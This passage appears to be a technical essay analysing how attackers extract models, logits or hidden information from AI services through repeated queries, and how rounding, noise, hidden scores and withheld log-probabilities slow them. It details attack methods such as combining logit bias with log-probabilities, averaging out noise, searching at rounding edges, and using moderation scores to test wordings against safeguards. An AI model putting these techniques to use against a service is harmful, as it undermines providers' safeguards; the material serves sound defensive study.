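Better engineering can lower these figures but not how fast they grow. Steinke proves that, for large k, any differentially private algorithm that answers k such queries has a worst-case error at least proportional to √k, up to the point where the answers are useless. Lebeda (2024), in *Better Gaussian Mechanism using Correlated Noise*, adds one random error that all the counts share and reduces the separate errors. For 10,000 counts, this cuts the noise from 100 units to 50.5. The exact composition formulas surveyed in *Composition Theorems for Multiple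 Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) also save only a constant factor.

When a database is large, the trade-off allows accurate answers to many queries. For example, noise of 757 in each of 10,000 counts is less than 0.1 percent of a population of one million. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, notes that a database of n people can answer nearly n² counting queries accurately. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) proves a matching upper limit for the simplest case, in which each query measures how common one attribute is. The proof uses fingerprinting codes, a tool from cryptography. According to *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024), Bun, Ullman and Vadhan were the first to adapt these codes to this purpose.

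Some algorithms get around the limit by coordinating the errors across answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes one called private multiplicative weights, which needs a number of records that grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. However, its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible records, and 100 yes-or-no attributes allow 2^100 of them. Ullman (2013) proved in *Answering n²⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾ Counting Queries with Differential Privacy Is Hard* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can privately answer about n² arbitrary counting queries on n records. Users could submit far more than 2^100 different photographs or texts, so a provider probably can't rely on such algorithms.

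The square-root law applies to an AI service if we replace the person's record with the fact the attacker wants to know. In the cat photograph example, that fact was whether a small change had lowered the score by 0.02. An attacker with k queries can spend half of them on the old picture and half on the new one, then compare the average scores. If the service adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every score, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 2σ/√k. For that standard deviation to equal the 0.02 step, σ must be 0.1 for 100 queries and 1 for 10,000. With a typical error of 1, a score between 0 and 1 is useless to anyone who queries once, but the attacker with 10,000 queries would still pick the right direction 84 percent of the time.

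### The least a useful answer can reveal

Differential privacy limits worst-case leakage, while information theory describes the same trade-off between leakage and utility on average. In *Differential Privacy*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) treat a query system as a channel from the secret data to the reported answer. Leakage is what the reported answer reveals about the data, and utility is what it reveals about the true answer. They measure leakage by comparing an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after seeing the reported answer.

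For one person's value, a differentially private answer can raise this chance by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 3 in Dev's case. A sharper formula in the same paper accounts for the number of possible values and gives a limit of 1.5. Dev's case reaches that limit, since the chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A system with a tiny average leakage is not necessarily differentially private, because it can still, on rare occasions, reveal someone's value outright.

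*Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases* (Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, 2011) uses rate-distortion theory, which determines how few bits can describe data to a given accuracy. It measures utility by distortion, the error in what the user receives, and privacy by equivocation, the attacker's remaining uncertainty. The simplest case is a yes-or-no fact that both the user and the attacker want to know, with yes and no equally likely. If the user accepts a share D of wrong answers, each answer must leak at least 1 − h(D) bits, where h is again the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event.

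| Share of wrong answers | Minimum leak per answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.92 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

The system in Dev's example is wrong one time in four and leaks 0.19 bits, which is the least that any system with that error rate can leak to an attacker. The table is also discouraging for an AI service, since few users would accept wrong answers 10 percent of the time, and even that error rate protects less than half of the bit.

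Utility and privacy conflict less when the user and the attacker want different facts. *Utility and Privacy of Data Sources* (2010) proves that the best possible combinations of the two are those of a code that must keep distortion below one limit and equivocation, the attacker's remaining uncertainty, above another. Such a code includes what the user needs and leaves out as much of the rest as it can. The gain depends on how closely the two facts are related. These results require a statistical model of the data and describe a release of many records rather than a conversation, so they are a weaker guide to attackers who adapt their queries.

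### Many records or one input

A database can hide individual records and still be useful because its users want totals. Vadhan shows how much noise this takes for an average over n people. One record can change the average by at most 1/n, so noise of about 1/(εn) is enough to hide it, and the noise shrinks as the database grows. With 10,000 people and an ε of 1, the noise is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

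Two election queries in the paper by Alvim and colleagues, both with an ε of ln 2 (about 0.7), show what happens without the slack. When a user asks how many votes a candidate received, a standard mechanism gives the exact count only about a third of the time. In a large election, though, its answer is within five votes of the true count 98 percent of the time, regardless of turnout. When the user asks which of six cities gave the candidate the most votes, a single vote could change the answer from any city to any other, and a wrong answer is useless. The best possible mechanism names the right city 29 percent of the time (2/7), compared with 17 percent for a blind guess.

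The label of a photograph is more like the city than the count. If a service had to hide the label itself to this standard, the formula behind the 2/7 would limit its accuracy to at most e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1), where m is the number of labels. With ten labels and an ε of 1, the limit is 23 percent. An accuracy of 95 percent would require an ε above 5, which protects very little because it lets the probability of an answer change by a factor of 171.

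Vadhan concludes that differential privacy is "not an achievable privacy notion" when the aim is to act on a specific individual, for example to find a candidate for a drug trial. Most AI services have this kind of aim, because they give an answer about a specific input.

In a survey where people randomize their own answers before submitting them, each answer is unreliable, but a researcher's average over n people is off by only about 1/(ε√n). With an AI service, averaging helps the attacker instead, because an honest user usually sees a single noisy answer while an attacker collects many and can average out the noise.

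A provider can do better than these limits suggest by hiding detail that only attackers need, such as a drop in confidence from 0.90 to 0.88. By Vadhan's postprocessing lemma, no later computation on a differentially private answer can weaken its guarantee, so an attacker can't restore the missing detail without further queries. The provider loses this advantage near the boundary between "cat" and "dog", where the honest user and the attacker both want the label.

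Honest users may also send different queries from attackers. If attackers send many nearly identical pictures and other people do not, a service can refuse queries or add noise only where queries cluster. The theorems allow this because they limit what a service can do against the worst possible queries, and it can still answer ordinary ones with fewer refusals or less noise.

### Answers that are harmless one by one

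The secret in a language model may be dangerous knowledge that an attacker could assemble from several harmless answers. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) study how to limit this. They distinguish a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who wants to become more certain of a forbidden conclusion and can use any answer that helps.

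Suppose the attacker believes a forbidden answer with probability p before the conversation and p′ after it. Glukhov and colleagues define the impermissible information leakage as

p′ · log(p′/p),

added up over all forbidden answers. An attacker whose belief in one such answer rises from 25 to 75 percent has gained about 1.2 bits. Mutual information would also count what the attacker learns about permitted answers, and this measure leaves that out. A service provides (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected leakage over any k interactions is at most ε, for every attacker the provider has considered. Here ε is an amount of information and not the parameter of differential privacy.

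Their composition bound assumes that a service leaks at most ε in any single interaction. For k interactions that the attacker plans in advance, the total leak is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between answers. That term can account for almost all of the total. Suppose one answer contains a random 20-bit number, and another contains the sum of that number and a secret 20-bit code, with any overflow dropped. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the code, so ε can be practically zero, but anyone who has both can recover the code by subtraction, the same calculation that exposed Dev's salary.

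According to Glukhov and colleagues, the extra term vanishes if the answers are independent of each other once the truth is fixed. The total would then be at most kε, but this is not true in general for their measure. Suppose there are three equally likely truths, A, B and C, and only A is forbidden knowledge. The model answers a certain question with yes if B is true, no if C is true, and yes or no at random if A is true. One answer leaves the attacker's belief in A at 1/3, so it leaks nothing. But if the attacker asks twice and gets a yes and a no, A must be true. Averaged over all outcomes, the two answers leak 0.14 bits, while the bound allows practically none. The bound does hold for ordinary mutual information. A provider should therefore count everything an answer reveals about the question, including the part that seems permissible.

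Glukhov and colleagues propose enforcing a limit with a service that returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise. If an unprotected answer can leak at most L bits, setting t to ε/L keeps the expected leak within ε. This reduces the service's usefulness to honest users in the same proportion. Suppose L is 2 bits and the provider wants to limit an attacker to 1 bit over 100 interactions. Even if the answers are independent, each interaction may leak only 0.01 bits, so t is 0.005 and the service answers one request in 200 on average.

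This trade-off agrees with the square-root law. The number of bits in a weak signal is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so noise proportional to √k makes the leak per answer proportional to 1/k.

A further theorem limits what an honest user can learn from an answer under any mechanism that keeps within the limit. The cap is ε, plus the part of the user's question that the attacker's question does not cover, plus whatever the answer reveals about permitted conclusions. A user with an unrelated question may lose little, but a security engineer who needs the same forbidden fact as an attacker can't learn much more than ε bits about it.

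These results would be hard to apply in practice. The provider would have to list the forbidden questions beforehand, decide which prior beliefs attackers might have, and know the largest leak that any prompt could cause. The composition bound also doesn't cover attackers who choose each query after reading the previous answer.

### Four predictions

Together, the theorems suggest four predictions about AI services that experiments can test.

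1. Independent noise raises the number of queries an attacker needs only in proportion to its variance. To detect a step of 0.02 with 98 percent reliability, the attacker needs about 200 answers for each of the two pictures if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 800 if it has a standard deviation of 0.2. An honest user who asks once bears the full error each time.

2. Coarser answers slow an attacker but do not stop one. If two pictures have different labels, the label changes somewhere on the line between them, and ten label-only answers can locate such a point to within one part in 1,024. Even if the answers give no sign of progress at all, the attacker can still search blindly.

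3. A service that wants to keep its total leakage below a fixed limit has to stop after a finite number of answers, or add more noise as the number grows. Repeating an earlier answer with the same persistent error costs nothing, because it contains nothing new, but answers to new queries do count. The limit must cover everything that one attacker receives, through however many accounts.

4. No control separates users who send the same queries. A service can react only to what it observes, so two people with identical queries and histories get the same treatment, whatever they intend. If their queries differ somewhat, the limit depends on the total variation distance, which Steinke uses to describe how well any test can tell two distributions apart. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. At a distance of 0.3, a filter that refuses 90 percent of attackers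 has to refuse at least 60 percent of honest users as well. To do better, the provider needs information from outside the queries, such as a verified identity.

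## Do rounding and hidden scores slow an attacker?

Statistical offices rounded their tables long before anyone sold access to a model, and they learned how readers can undo the rounding by combining figures. The simplest method is fixed rounding, which reports every count as the nearest multiple of a base such as 5. Suppose a town has four districts, and the office publishes 5 cases of a rare disease for each district and 10 for the whole town. A published 5 can stand for anything from 3 to 7, so the town has at least 12 cases. It also has at most 12, because 13 would be rounded to 15. Every district therefore has exactly 3 cases.

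Random rounding moves a count up or down at random, with odds that keep the average correct. With base 5, a count of 3 becomes 5 with probability 3/5 and 0 with probability 2/5. Statistics Canada has used this method with base 5, and Statistics New Zealand with base 3.

The British census of 1971 used a gentler method, later called Barnardisation after the statistician George Barnard. The census office randomly added 1 to some counts, subtracted 1 from others and left the rest alone. It computed each table's totals from the adjusted counts to keep the table consistent. But a count that appears in two separately adjusted tables can have two different values. If it is 1 in one table and 3 in the other, the true count must be 2. A reader who finds an unadjusted total for a larger area can also subtract the adjusted tables from it. The office usually chose a low probability of adjustment, so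 a published 1 was quite likely to be a real 1. British censuses from 2001 onwards have not used the method.

If a service uses fixed rounding for its scores, an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query, just as with persistent noise. The attacker has to ask different questions whose answers overlap.

### A step too small to see

Suppose a service reports its scores to two decimal places. The cat photograph has a true score of 0.903, and a small change to the picture lowers it to 0.902. Both scores appear as 0.90, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped. The reported score changes only when the true score crosses a rounding edge, such as 0.895 or 0.905. These edges are 0.01 apart, so a 0.001 change in the true score from a random starting point has a one in ten chance of crossing an edge.

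We can express this in bits per query. Suppose the attacker knows that a change will move the score by 0.001 and considers up and down equally likely. An exact score reveals the direction, so it leaks 1 bit. A score rounded to 0.01 reveals the direction one time in ten and otherwise gives no information about it, so it leaks 0.1 bits on average. An attacker who keeps the same strategy then needs about ten times as many queries. Rounding to 0.1 reduces the leak to 0.01 bits and increases the number of queries about a hundredfold.

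The attacker can respond by taking larger steps, since any step that moves the score by at least 0.01 changes the reported figure. Larger steps also make slopes easier to estimate. Rounding can distort the difference between two scores by up to 0.01, which is half of a true difference of 0.02 but only a tenth of a true difference of 0.1. However, a large step uses more of the permitted change to the picture, and a slope measured over a long distance predicts the effect of a small change less accurately.

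The attacker can also work at a rounding edge. If an input's true score is almost exactly 0.895, any change that lowers the score produces 0.89 and any change that raises it produces 0.90, so each answer again gives the attacker a full bit of information. Finding such an input takes few extra queries. An edge always lies between two inputs with different reported scores, and halving the distance between them ten times locates it as precisely as it would a boundary between labels. An attacker who then tests 100 small changes from that point uses about 110 queries in total, compared with 100 for exact scores and about 1,000 for rounded scores away from an edge. The saving is smaller if the attacker has to find a new edge after every successful step.

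Label-only access is the coarsest kind of rounding. The output changes only when an input crosses a boundary between labels, which may be far from the attacker's starting point. When scores are rounded to 0.01, the true score is never more than 0.005 from a value where the output changes. Rounding scores therefore protects a service much less than hiding them does, even though both usually conceal a score change of 0.001.

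Rounding hides more when the model is very confident. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 both appear as 1.00, although the first leaves ten times as much probability for all other labels. An attacker who starts from a clear picture of a cat may see no change in the rounded score until the true score drops below 0.995.

### Searching with comparisons alone

At a rounding edge, the attacker learns whether a change lowered the score but not by how much. That can be enough to search efficiently. Suppose someone wants to find the lowest point of a valley and can only ask which of two places is lower. Golden-section search, a standard method, discards about 38 percent of the remaining range with each comparison, so fifteen comparisons narrow the position to a thousandth of the original range.

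Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out what happens in many dimensions. They consider functions shaped like a smooth bowl, which curve upwards in every direction at no less than some minimum rate and whose slope never changes too abruptly. The searcher names two points, x and y, and learns which has the lower value. The answer is correct with a probability of at least

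1/2 + min{δ₀, μ · |f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1)},

where δ₀ and μ are constants. If κ is 1, the answers are equally reliable however close the two values are, and comparisons without any errors are the best case of this kind. If κ is greater than 1, the answer approaches a coin toss as the two values approach each other. Adding normally distributed noise to the values before comparing them gives a κ of 2.

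Let n be the number of dimensions and T the number of comparisons. When the comparisons have constant reliability (κ = 1), a method that improves one coordinate at a time reduces the remaining error to about e^(−c√(T/n)), where c varies only slowly with T and n. When noise makes close comparisons unreliable (κ = 2), no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than √(n/T). Reducing the error from 1/100 to 1/10,000 therefore takes about four times as many comparisons in the first case and about 10,000 times as many in the second.

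Jamieson and colleagues also prove that a searcher who sees the noisy values can't beat the √(n/T) rate either. So if a service already adds noise to its scores, hiding the digits as well should add little protection against a patient attacker. Without noise, the fast result may still apply, but only if the attacker can still compare inputs whose scores are close. Two equal rounded scores give no comparison, so the fast result applies to rounded scores only to the extent that the attacker can work at the edge between two rounded values.

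Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, show more precisely how little a searcher gains from seeing exact values instead of comparisons. They study a wider class of functions, which may also have flat stretches. If A is the accuracy the searcher wants, relative to the size of the problem, and d is the number of dimensions, their method needs about d√A comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best methods with exact values also need about d√A queries, and no method can do substantially better when A is between 32 and d². This lower limit also applies to comparisons, because anyone who has two values can compare them.

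The table shows the orders of magnitude for 1,000 dimensions and an A of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the searcher sees | Method | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Earlier method that follows slopes | 10,000,000 |
| Comparisons | Earlier method that cuts away regions | 1,000,000 |
| Comparisons | Richtárik and Mahran | 100,000 |
| Exact values | Best known | 100,000 |

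The omitted factors matter in practice, since one of them is about 17 at these settings. The new method works even though comparisons reveal only the direction of a slope, not its steepness. Doubling every value of a function, for example, would leave all the comparisons the same. Richtárik and Mahran use only directions and show that majority votes preserve the speed when each comparison is correct with a fixed probability above one half.

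*On quasi-convex smooth optimization problems by a comparison oracle* (2024) extends comparison-based search to quasi-convex functions. These can curve upward or downward, as long as the points where the function is below any given value form a convex region. A neural network's score may not meet even this weaker condition, because it can have many separate dips where a search may get stuck with or without exact scores. The theorems therefore don't predict how many queries an attack on a real classifier needs, but they suggest that when such a search is hard, the lack of exact scores is not the main reason. Kaneko and Baldwin reported in October 2025 that text alone can also guide an attacker's search.

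### Rounded confidences in 2016

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, carried out an early test of rounding against model extraction. Their targets included models that they had trained themselves on the services of Amazon and BigML. Many of these used logistic regression, which for two labels computes a score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

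where x is the input, w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. The logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), is simply w·x + β. Each exact score thus gives one linear equation, and d + 1 of them are usually enough to find all the parameters. A version with ten labels works similarly. On Amazon's service, 650 queries costing 7 cents yielded a copy of a model for handwritten digits that agreed with the original on every input tested.

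Rounding makes these equations slightly wrong. A score reported as 0.90 can be anything from 0.895 to 0.905, so the logarithm of the odds lies between 2.14 and 2.25. With four decimals, the range is a hundred times narrower. An attacker can send more queries to get more equations and balance out the errors, much as someone can reconstruct a database from inexact totals.

Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. At the time, BigML already rounded to five decimals, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits.

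Rounding worked better for decision trees, which sort each input through a series of questions until it reaches an end point called a leaf. The attackers used the exact score to recognise when two inputs had reached the same leaf. Rounding to three or four decimals gave different leaves the same score, which severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees. Two of them were no harder to extract until the scores had only two decimals. Rounding therefore does more to hinder an attacker who uses scores as identifiers than one who uses their size and can tolerate some error.

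Hiding the scores completely had a larger effect. For logistic models with several labels, label-only extraction took 26,000 queries on average to reach 99.9 percent agreement, about 100 times as many as with scores. For two-label models, it took 827 queries on average to reach 99 percent agreement.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were so small. The label-only attack on neural networks used 108,200 queries per model, at 100 queries per parameter, so each network had only about 1,100 parameters. At the same rate, copying a model with a billion parameters would take 100 billion queries. Nobody knows whether the rate would stay the same, but copying a modern language model completely this way looks impractical.

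### One layer of a production model

Part of a model may be enough for an attacker. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of language models that OpenAI offered to customers. This layer turns the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand, so the logits can't all vary independently. The way they vary together across many prompts reveals both h and the layer itself, except for an unknown h-by-h transformation.

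OpenAI approved the experiments in advance and confirmed that the sizes were correct.

| Model | Value of h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

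The attack relied on two features of the interface, log-probabilities and logit bias. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens, and OpenAI returned the top five. Logit bias lets a user raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of the answer. Both have legitimate uses. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes using log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is in its classifications. But a user who could combine the two features could recover the logit of any token, including tokens that would never normally reach the top five.

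With both features, the attack needed 0.25 queries per logit. Without log-probabilities, the attacker sees only which token scores highest, and the best attack needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many. To find an h of 2,048, an attacker needs roughly 2,048 logits for each of 2,048 prompts, or 4.2 million in total. At these rates, that takes about 1 million queries with log-probabilities and about 15.5 million without them.

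Carlini and colleagues also calculated how much a better attack could save. OpenAI's interface allowed a user to bias up to 300 tokens at once, so they assumed 300 possible answers to each query. By the same count as for Dev's salary, the minimum number of queries needed to locate a logit within a range of 100 to an accuracy of ε is

log₂(100/ε) / log₂ 300.

For a precision of 6 to 23 bits, this gives a minimum of 1.53 to 3.57 queries per logit. The attack that needed 3.7 queries per logit achieved 18 bits of precision, for which the minimum is about 3.0. So even a perfect attack of this kind would save less than a fifth of the queries and would still need about 12 times as many as the attack that used log-probabilities.

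The bound assumes that the logits are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Carlini and colleagues consider a uniform distribution unrealistic, since most logits probably cluster around a typical value, which would make them easier to guess. Independence can't hold across many prompts either, because the attack depends on the logits varying together. An attacker who already knows the final layer could work out a complete list of logits from about h of them. The figures from 1.53 to 3.57 are best read as applying to an attacker who doesn't know the final layer and measures logits one prompt at a time.

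Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues informed the companies whose services they knew were vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI kept both logit bias and log-probabilities but stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. This resembles a database rule that allows two queries separately but forbids the combination that would isolate one person. Honest users also lose less than they would if either feature were removed.

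Rounding a model's parameters did not slow the attack. Companies often store parameters with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16 to save memory. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Llama-7B, an open-weight model, and found h with the same number of queries at each precision. This is probably because rounding produces a slightly different model, whose logits still depend on only h numbers.

### What OpenAI discloses in late 2026

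OpenAI now returns fewer numbers from its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request log-probabilities when a model reasons before it answers. They can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so these two models never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still return them with reasoning switched off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which already appears in examples in OpenAI's reasoning documentation. It is less clear whether the models in the guide accept logit bias. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models did not, but the guide doesn't list it among the settings that developers have to remove.

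OpenAI does not explain why it withholds log-probabilities, either in this guide or in the 3 September entry in its *Changelog* (2026), which announced the restriction for GPT-6 Astra. Security is a plausible motive, given the changes of 2024. Another possible reason is that the probabilities would be a poor measure of confidence, because after a model has reasoned its way to a conclusion, the words of its answer may be almost certain even if the conclusion is wrong. Developers had already noticed gaps in earlier models' support for log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer asks for either working log-probabilities or a clear error message.

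OpenAI also hides the full reasoning of these models. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that ChatGPT shows only summaries, while the programming interface sends developers an encrypted copy of the raw text. Developers can't read this copy, but according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, they can send it back with their next message so that a conversation can continue even if OpenAI stores nothing.

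This restriction may matter more than the one on log-probabilities. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, attackers who could read a model's reasoning needed even fewer queries than those who had logits. However, the interface still reports how many tokens a request used, which can indicate how long the model reasoned. If that number can take 4,096 values, it could carry up to 12 bits of information. It is unknown how much of this would help an attacker.

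In June 2026, OpenAI made moderation scores easier to get by offering them in the same response as the model's answer. These scores rate both the user's input and the model's output for harmful content. Developers can use them to filter what their customers write, but a user can also use them to check whether a new wording rates as more or less harmful than the last. How useful they are to an attacker depends on how closely the moderation model resembles the safeguards the attacker wants to get past.

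Attackers can still practise on a surrogate model whose reasoning is visible. OpenAI itself publishes the gpt-oss open-weight models, and a user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* points out that these give full access to their reasoning.

### Loss values from fine-tuning

A provider that hides its scores may still disclose them through fine-tuning, a service in which customers train a model further on their own examples. Such services commonly report the training loss so that customers can see whether the training is working. For language models, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token, so a customer who sees the loss also learns the average log-probability of those tokens.

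Suppose a customer's only example has one correct token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.900. The loss before any training is 0.105. If a small change to the example lowers the probability to 0.899, the loss rises to 0.106. Rounding the score to two decimals would usually hide this change, but a loss reported to three decimals always shows it.

Here the provider can report the average loss over many examples, which it can't do for ordinary queries. This works like the minimum group size in a database, and a customer could get around it in the same way, by changing one example and subtracting the two averages. Rounding makes the subtraction much less precise. With 100 examples of one token each and averages rounded to three decimals, the customer's estimate of the change in one example's loss can be off by up to 0.1, about 90 times the change in this case. Honest customers lose little,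 because they want to know how the training is going across all their examples.

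## Does noise in the answers slow an attacker?

Rounding completely hides a small change in a score unless the change moves the score across a rounding boundary. Noise leaves the change in the answer but adds a random error that may be much larger. An attacker can shrink that error by repeating the query and averaging the answers, so the protection depends on how many repetitions this takes.

### The price of averaging

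Suppose a small change to the cat photograph raises its score by d when the attacker adds it and lowers the score by d when they subtract it. The attacker queries both versions, and the service adds independent noise with standard deviation s to each score. The true difference within the pair is 2d, and the error in that difference has a standard deviation of s√2. Averaging over n pairs reduces the error to s√(2/n). Signal and noise are equally large when

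2d = s√(2/n), which gives n = s²/(2d²).

With s = 0.01 and d = 0.001, this comes to 50 pairs, or 100 queries. The attacker then picks the right direction 84 percent of the time. Higher reliability costs more:

| Noise s in each score | Pairs for 84% reliability | Pairs for 98% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 211 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 844 |
| 0.04 | 800 | 3,374 |

Under the square-root law, doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries an attacker needs and doubles the error for everyone. At first, this seems to favor the provider. With s = 0.01, an honest user typically sees 0.89 or 0.91 instead of 0.90, while the attacker needs 100 queries for a comparison that took two without noise.

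However, n depends only on the ratio of s to d. An attacker who makes changes that move the score by 0.01 instead of 0.001 gets the right direction from a single pair 92 percent of the time. Larger changes have the same drawbacks here as against rounding.

An attacker can also accept mistakes. With one pair per step and d = 0.001, the attacker chooses correctly 56 percent of the time, so 100 steps yield about 11 steps of net progress. Each step of net progress therefore takes about 9 pairs, compared with 73 for an attacker who uses 50 pairs on each decision. Doubling the noise only doubles the number of pairs, to about 18. The wrong steps still alter the picture, though, and use up the permitted change, so the quadratic law applies mainly when the limit on that change is tight.

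Better search methods cannot fully overcome the noise. Jamieson and colleagues proved that, for bowl-shaped functions, the guaranteed error after T noisy queries falls no faster than 1/√T. To see why, suppose two bowls have the same values except near the bottom, where they differ by about e and have their lowest points in different places. A searcher who cannot tell the bowls apart will be off by roughly e in one of them. Telling them apart takes about s²/e² queries, where s is the standard deviation of the noise, so T queries leave an error of about s/√T. The number of queries needed also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

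This bound applies to finding the lowest point, which an attacker rarely needs. If the gap between the two highest scores could fall as low as −0.3, any picture with a gap below zero would be enough, so the attacker could tolerate an error of 0.3. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values and noise of 0.01, the bound is then roughly 170 queries, ignoring constants.

### Noise in the picture

Many defences add noise to the input instead of the scores. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studies one that adds a small random error to every pixel of each query and returns the model's answer for the altered picture. Let ν be the size of this error and μ the size of the attacker's trial changes. For attacks that estimate slopes, the paper proves that the number of queries sufficient for the attacker grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)².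 When ν is ten times μ, doubling ν raises this number about 3.7-fold, close to the fourfold increase under the averaging law.

This theorem gives a number of queries that is enough for the attacker, but a provider would need one that gives a number that is too small. The result for trial-and-error attacks has the same limitation, because it puts an upper limit on how often noise can reverse a comparison but doesn't show that noise ever reverses one.

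The experiments are more informative. Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per picture and let the attackers choose the step size and number of repetitions that worked best. They used pictures from CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

| | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, with noise | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
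| Model's accuracy | 96.6% | 93.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| Success of Square Attack | 98% | 88% | 100% | 90% |
| Success of Bandit attack | 97% | 52% | 98% | 46% |
| Success of ECO attack | 100% | 31% | 100% | 46% |

Square Attack, which changes square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help, was already the strongest of these methods in 2021. On ImageNet, its successful runs took 82 queries on average with the defence and 77 without it, so a provider who gave up two or three points of accuracy got little protection against it.

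Repeating queries helped some attacks and hurt others. With a fixed total of 10,000 queries, sending each query ten times raised Square Attack's success rate from 70 to 88 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 65 to 83 percent on ImageNet. For NES, an attack that estimates gradients, the success rate on ImageNet fell slightly, from 24 to 22 percent. Qin and colleagues suggest that the repetitions left NES too few queries for new steps.

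The defence worked better on models that tolerated more noise. After fine-tuning on noisy pictures, the CIFAR-10 model was still 92.4 percent accurate with two and a half times as much noise, and Square Attack succeeded 62 percent of the time. Against a model trained on adversarial examples, the attack succeeded 27 percent of the time, but that model was only 87.4 percent accurate.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, show why even weaker noise can hinder a label-only attacker. Half the noise that Qin and colleagues used lowered accuracy from 91.3 to 90.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1 to 75.5 percent on ImageNet. It changed about 2 percent of the labels for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but about a quarter of the answers in four label-only attacks, because such attacks work close to the boundary between labels. The averaging law doesn't capture this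 difference, which favours the defender.

Byun and colleagues then let a label-only attack called HopSkipJump repeat each query and take the majority label. Without noise, this attack succeeded on 89 percent of the CIFAR-10 images within 5,000 queries.

| Total queries per picture | Success without repetition | Success with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 times each) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 times each) |
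| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 times each) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 times each) |

Repetition began to help the attacker at around 50,000 queries. Even with 40 times as many queries as before, the attacker reached only about half the original success rate.

Score-based attackers have an easier task. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the same noise shifted the gap between the top two scores with a standard deviation of 0.04. By the averaging law, an attacker needs 800 pairs for a step that moves the gap by 0.001, but only 8 for a step that moves it by 0.01.

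Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging cannot recover the true score, because a network's average answer over noisy copies of a picture differs from its answer for the clean picture. Their example is a function that sums the squares of its input values. When all 150,528 values are zero, the true answer is 0, but adding noise of 0.01 to each value raises the average answer to about 15. This error would mislead someone who wanted the value itself but not an optimizer, because the average is too high by the same 15 at every input and the differences between inputs remain correct. In real networks the error varies more from input to input, so averaging may still leave some misleading differences.

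### Errors that stay the same

A service can make exact repetition useless with persistent noise, for instance by computing the error from the input and a secret key.

Diffix, the family of commercial database systems defeated by reconstruction attacks, relied on this idea. It computed its errors from the conditions in a query and the set of people who met them. An analyst could get around this by adding a condition that excluded nobody. In Dev's department, "joined before 2020" and "joined before 2020 and earns more than 1,000" select the same three people, so the true totals are identical, but part of the error is new. Researchers used such equivalent queries to separate private data from the noise. If the whole error were new each time, averaging the answers to 100 equivalent queries would reduce the typical error to a tenth.

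Equivalent queries are even easier to find for an AI service. Raising or lowering a single colour value in a photograph by the smallest possible amount gives about 300,000 variants. They all have nearly the same true score, but each would have its own error if the service computed the error from the exact input. An attacker could then average the scores of these variants to reduce the error, as the averaging law describes.

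The provider could respond by giving similar pictures similar errors. Unfortunately, errors that two pictures share cancel when the attacker subtracts one score from the other. If the errors within a pair have a correlation of r, and different pairs are independent, the number of pairs becomes

n = s²(1 − r)/(2d²).

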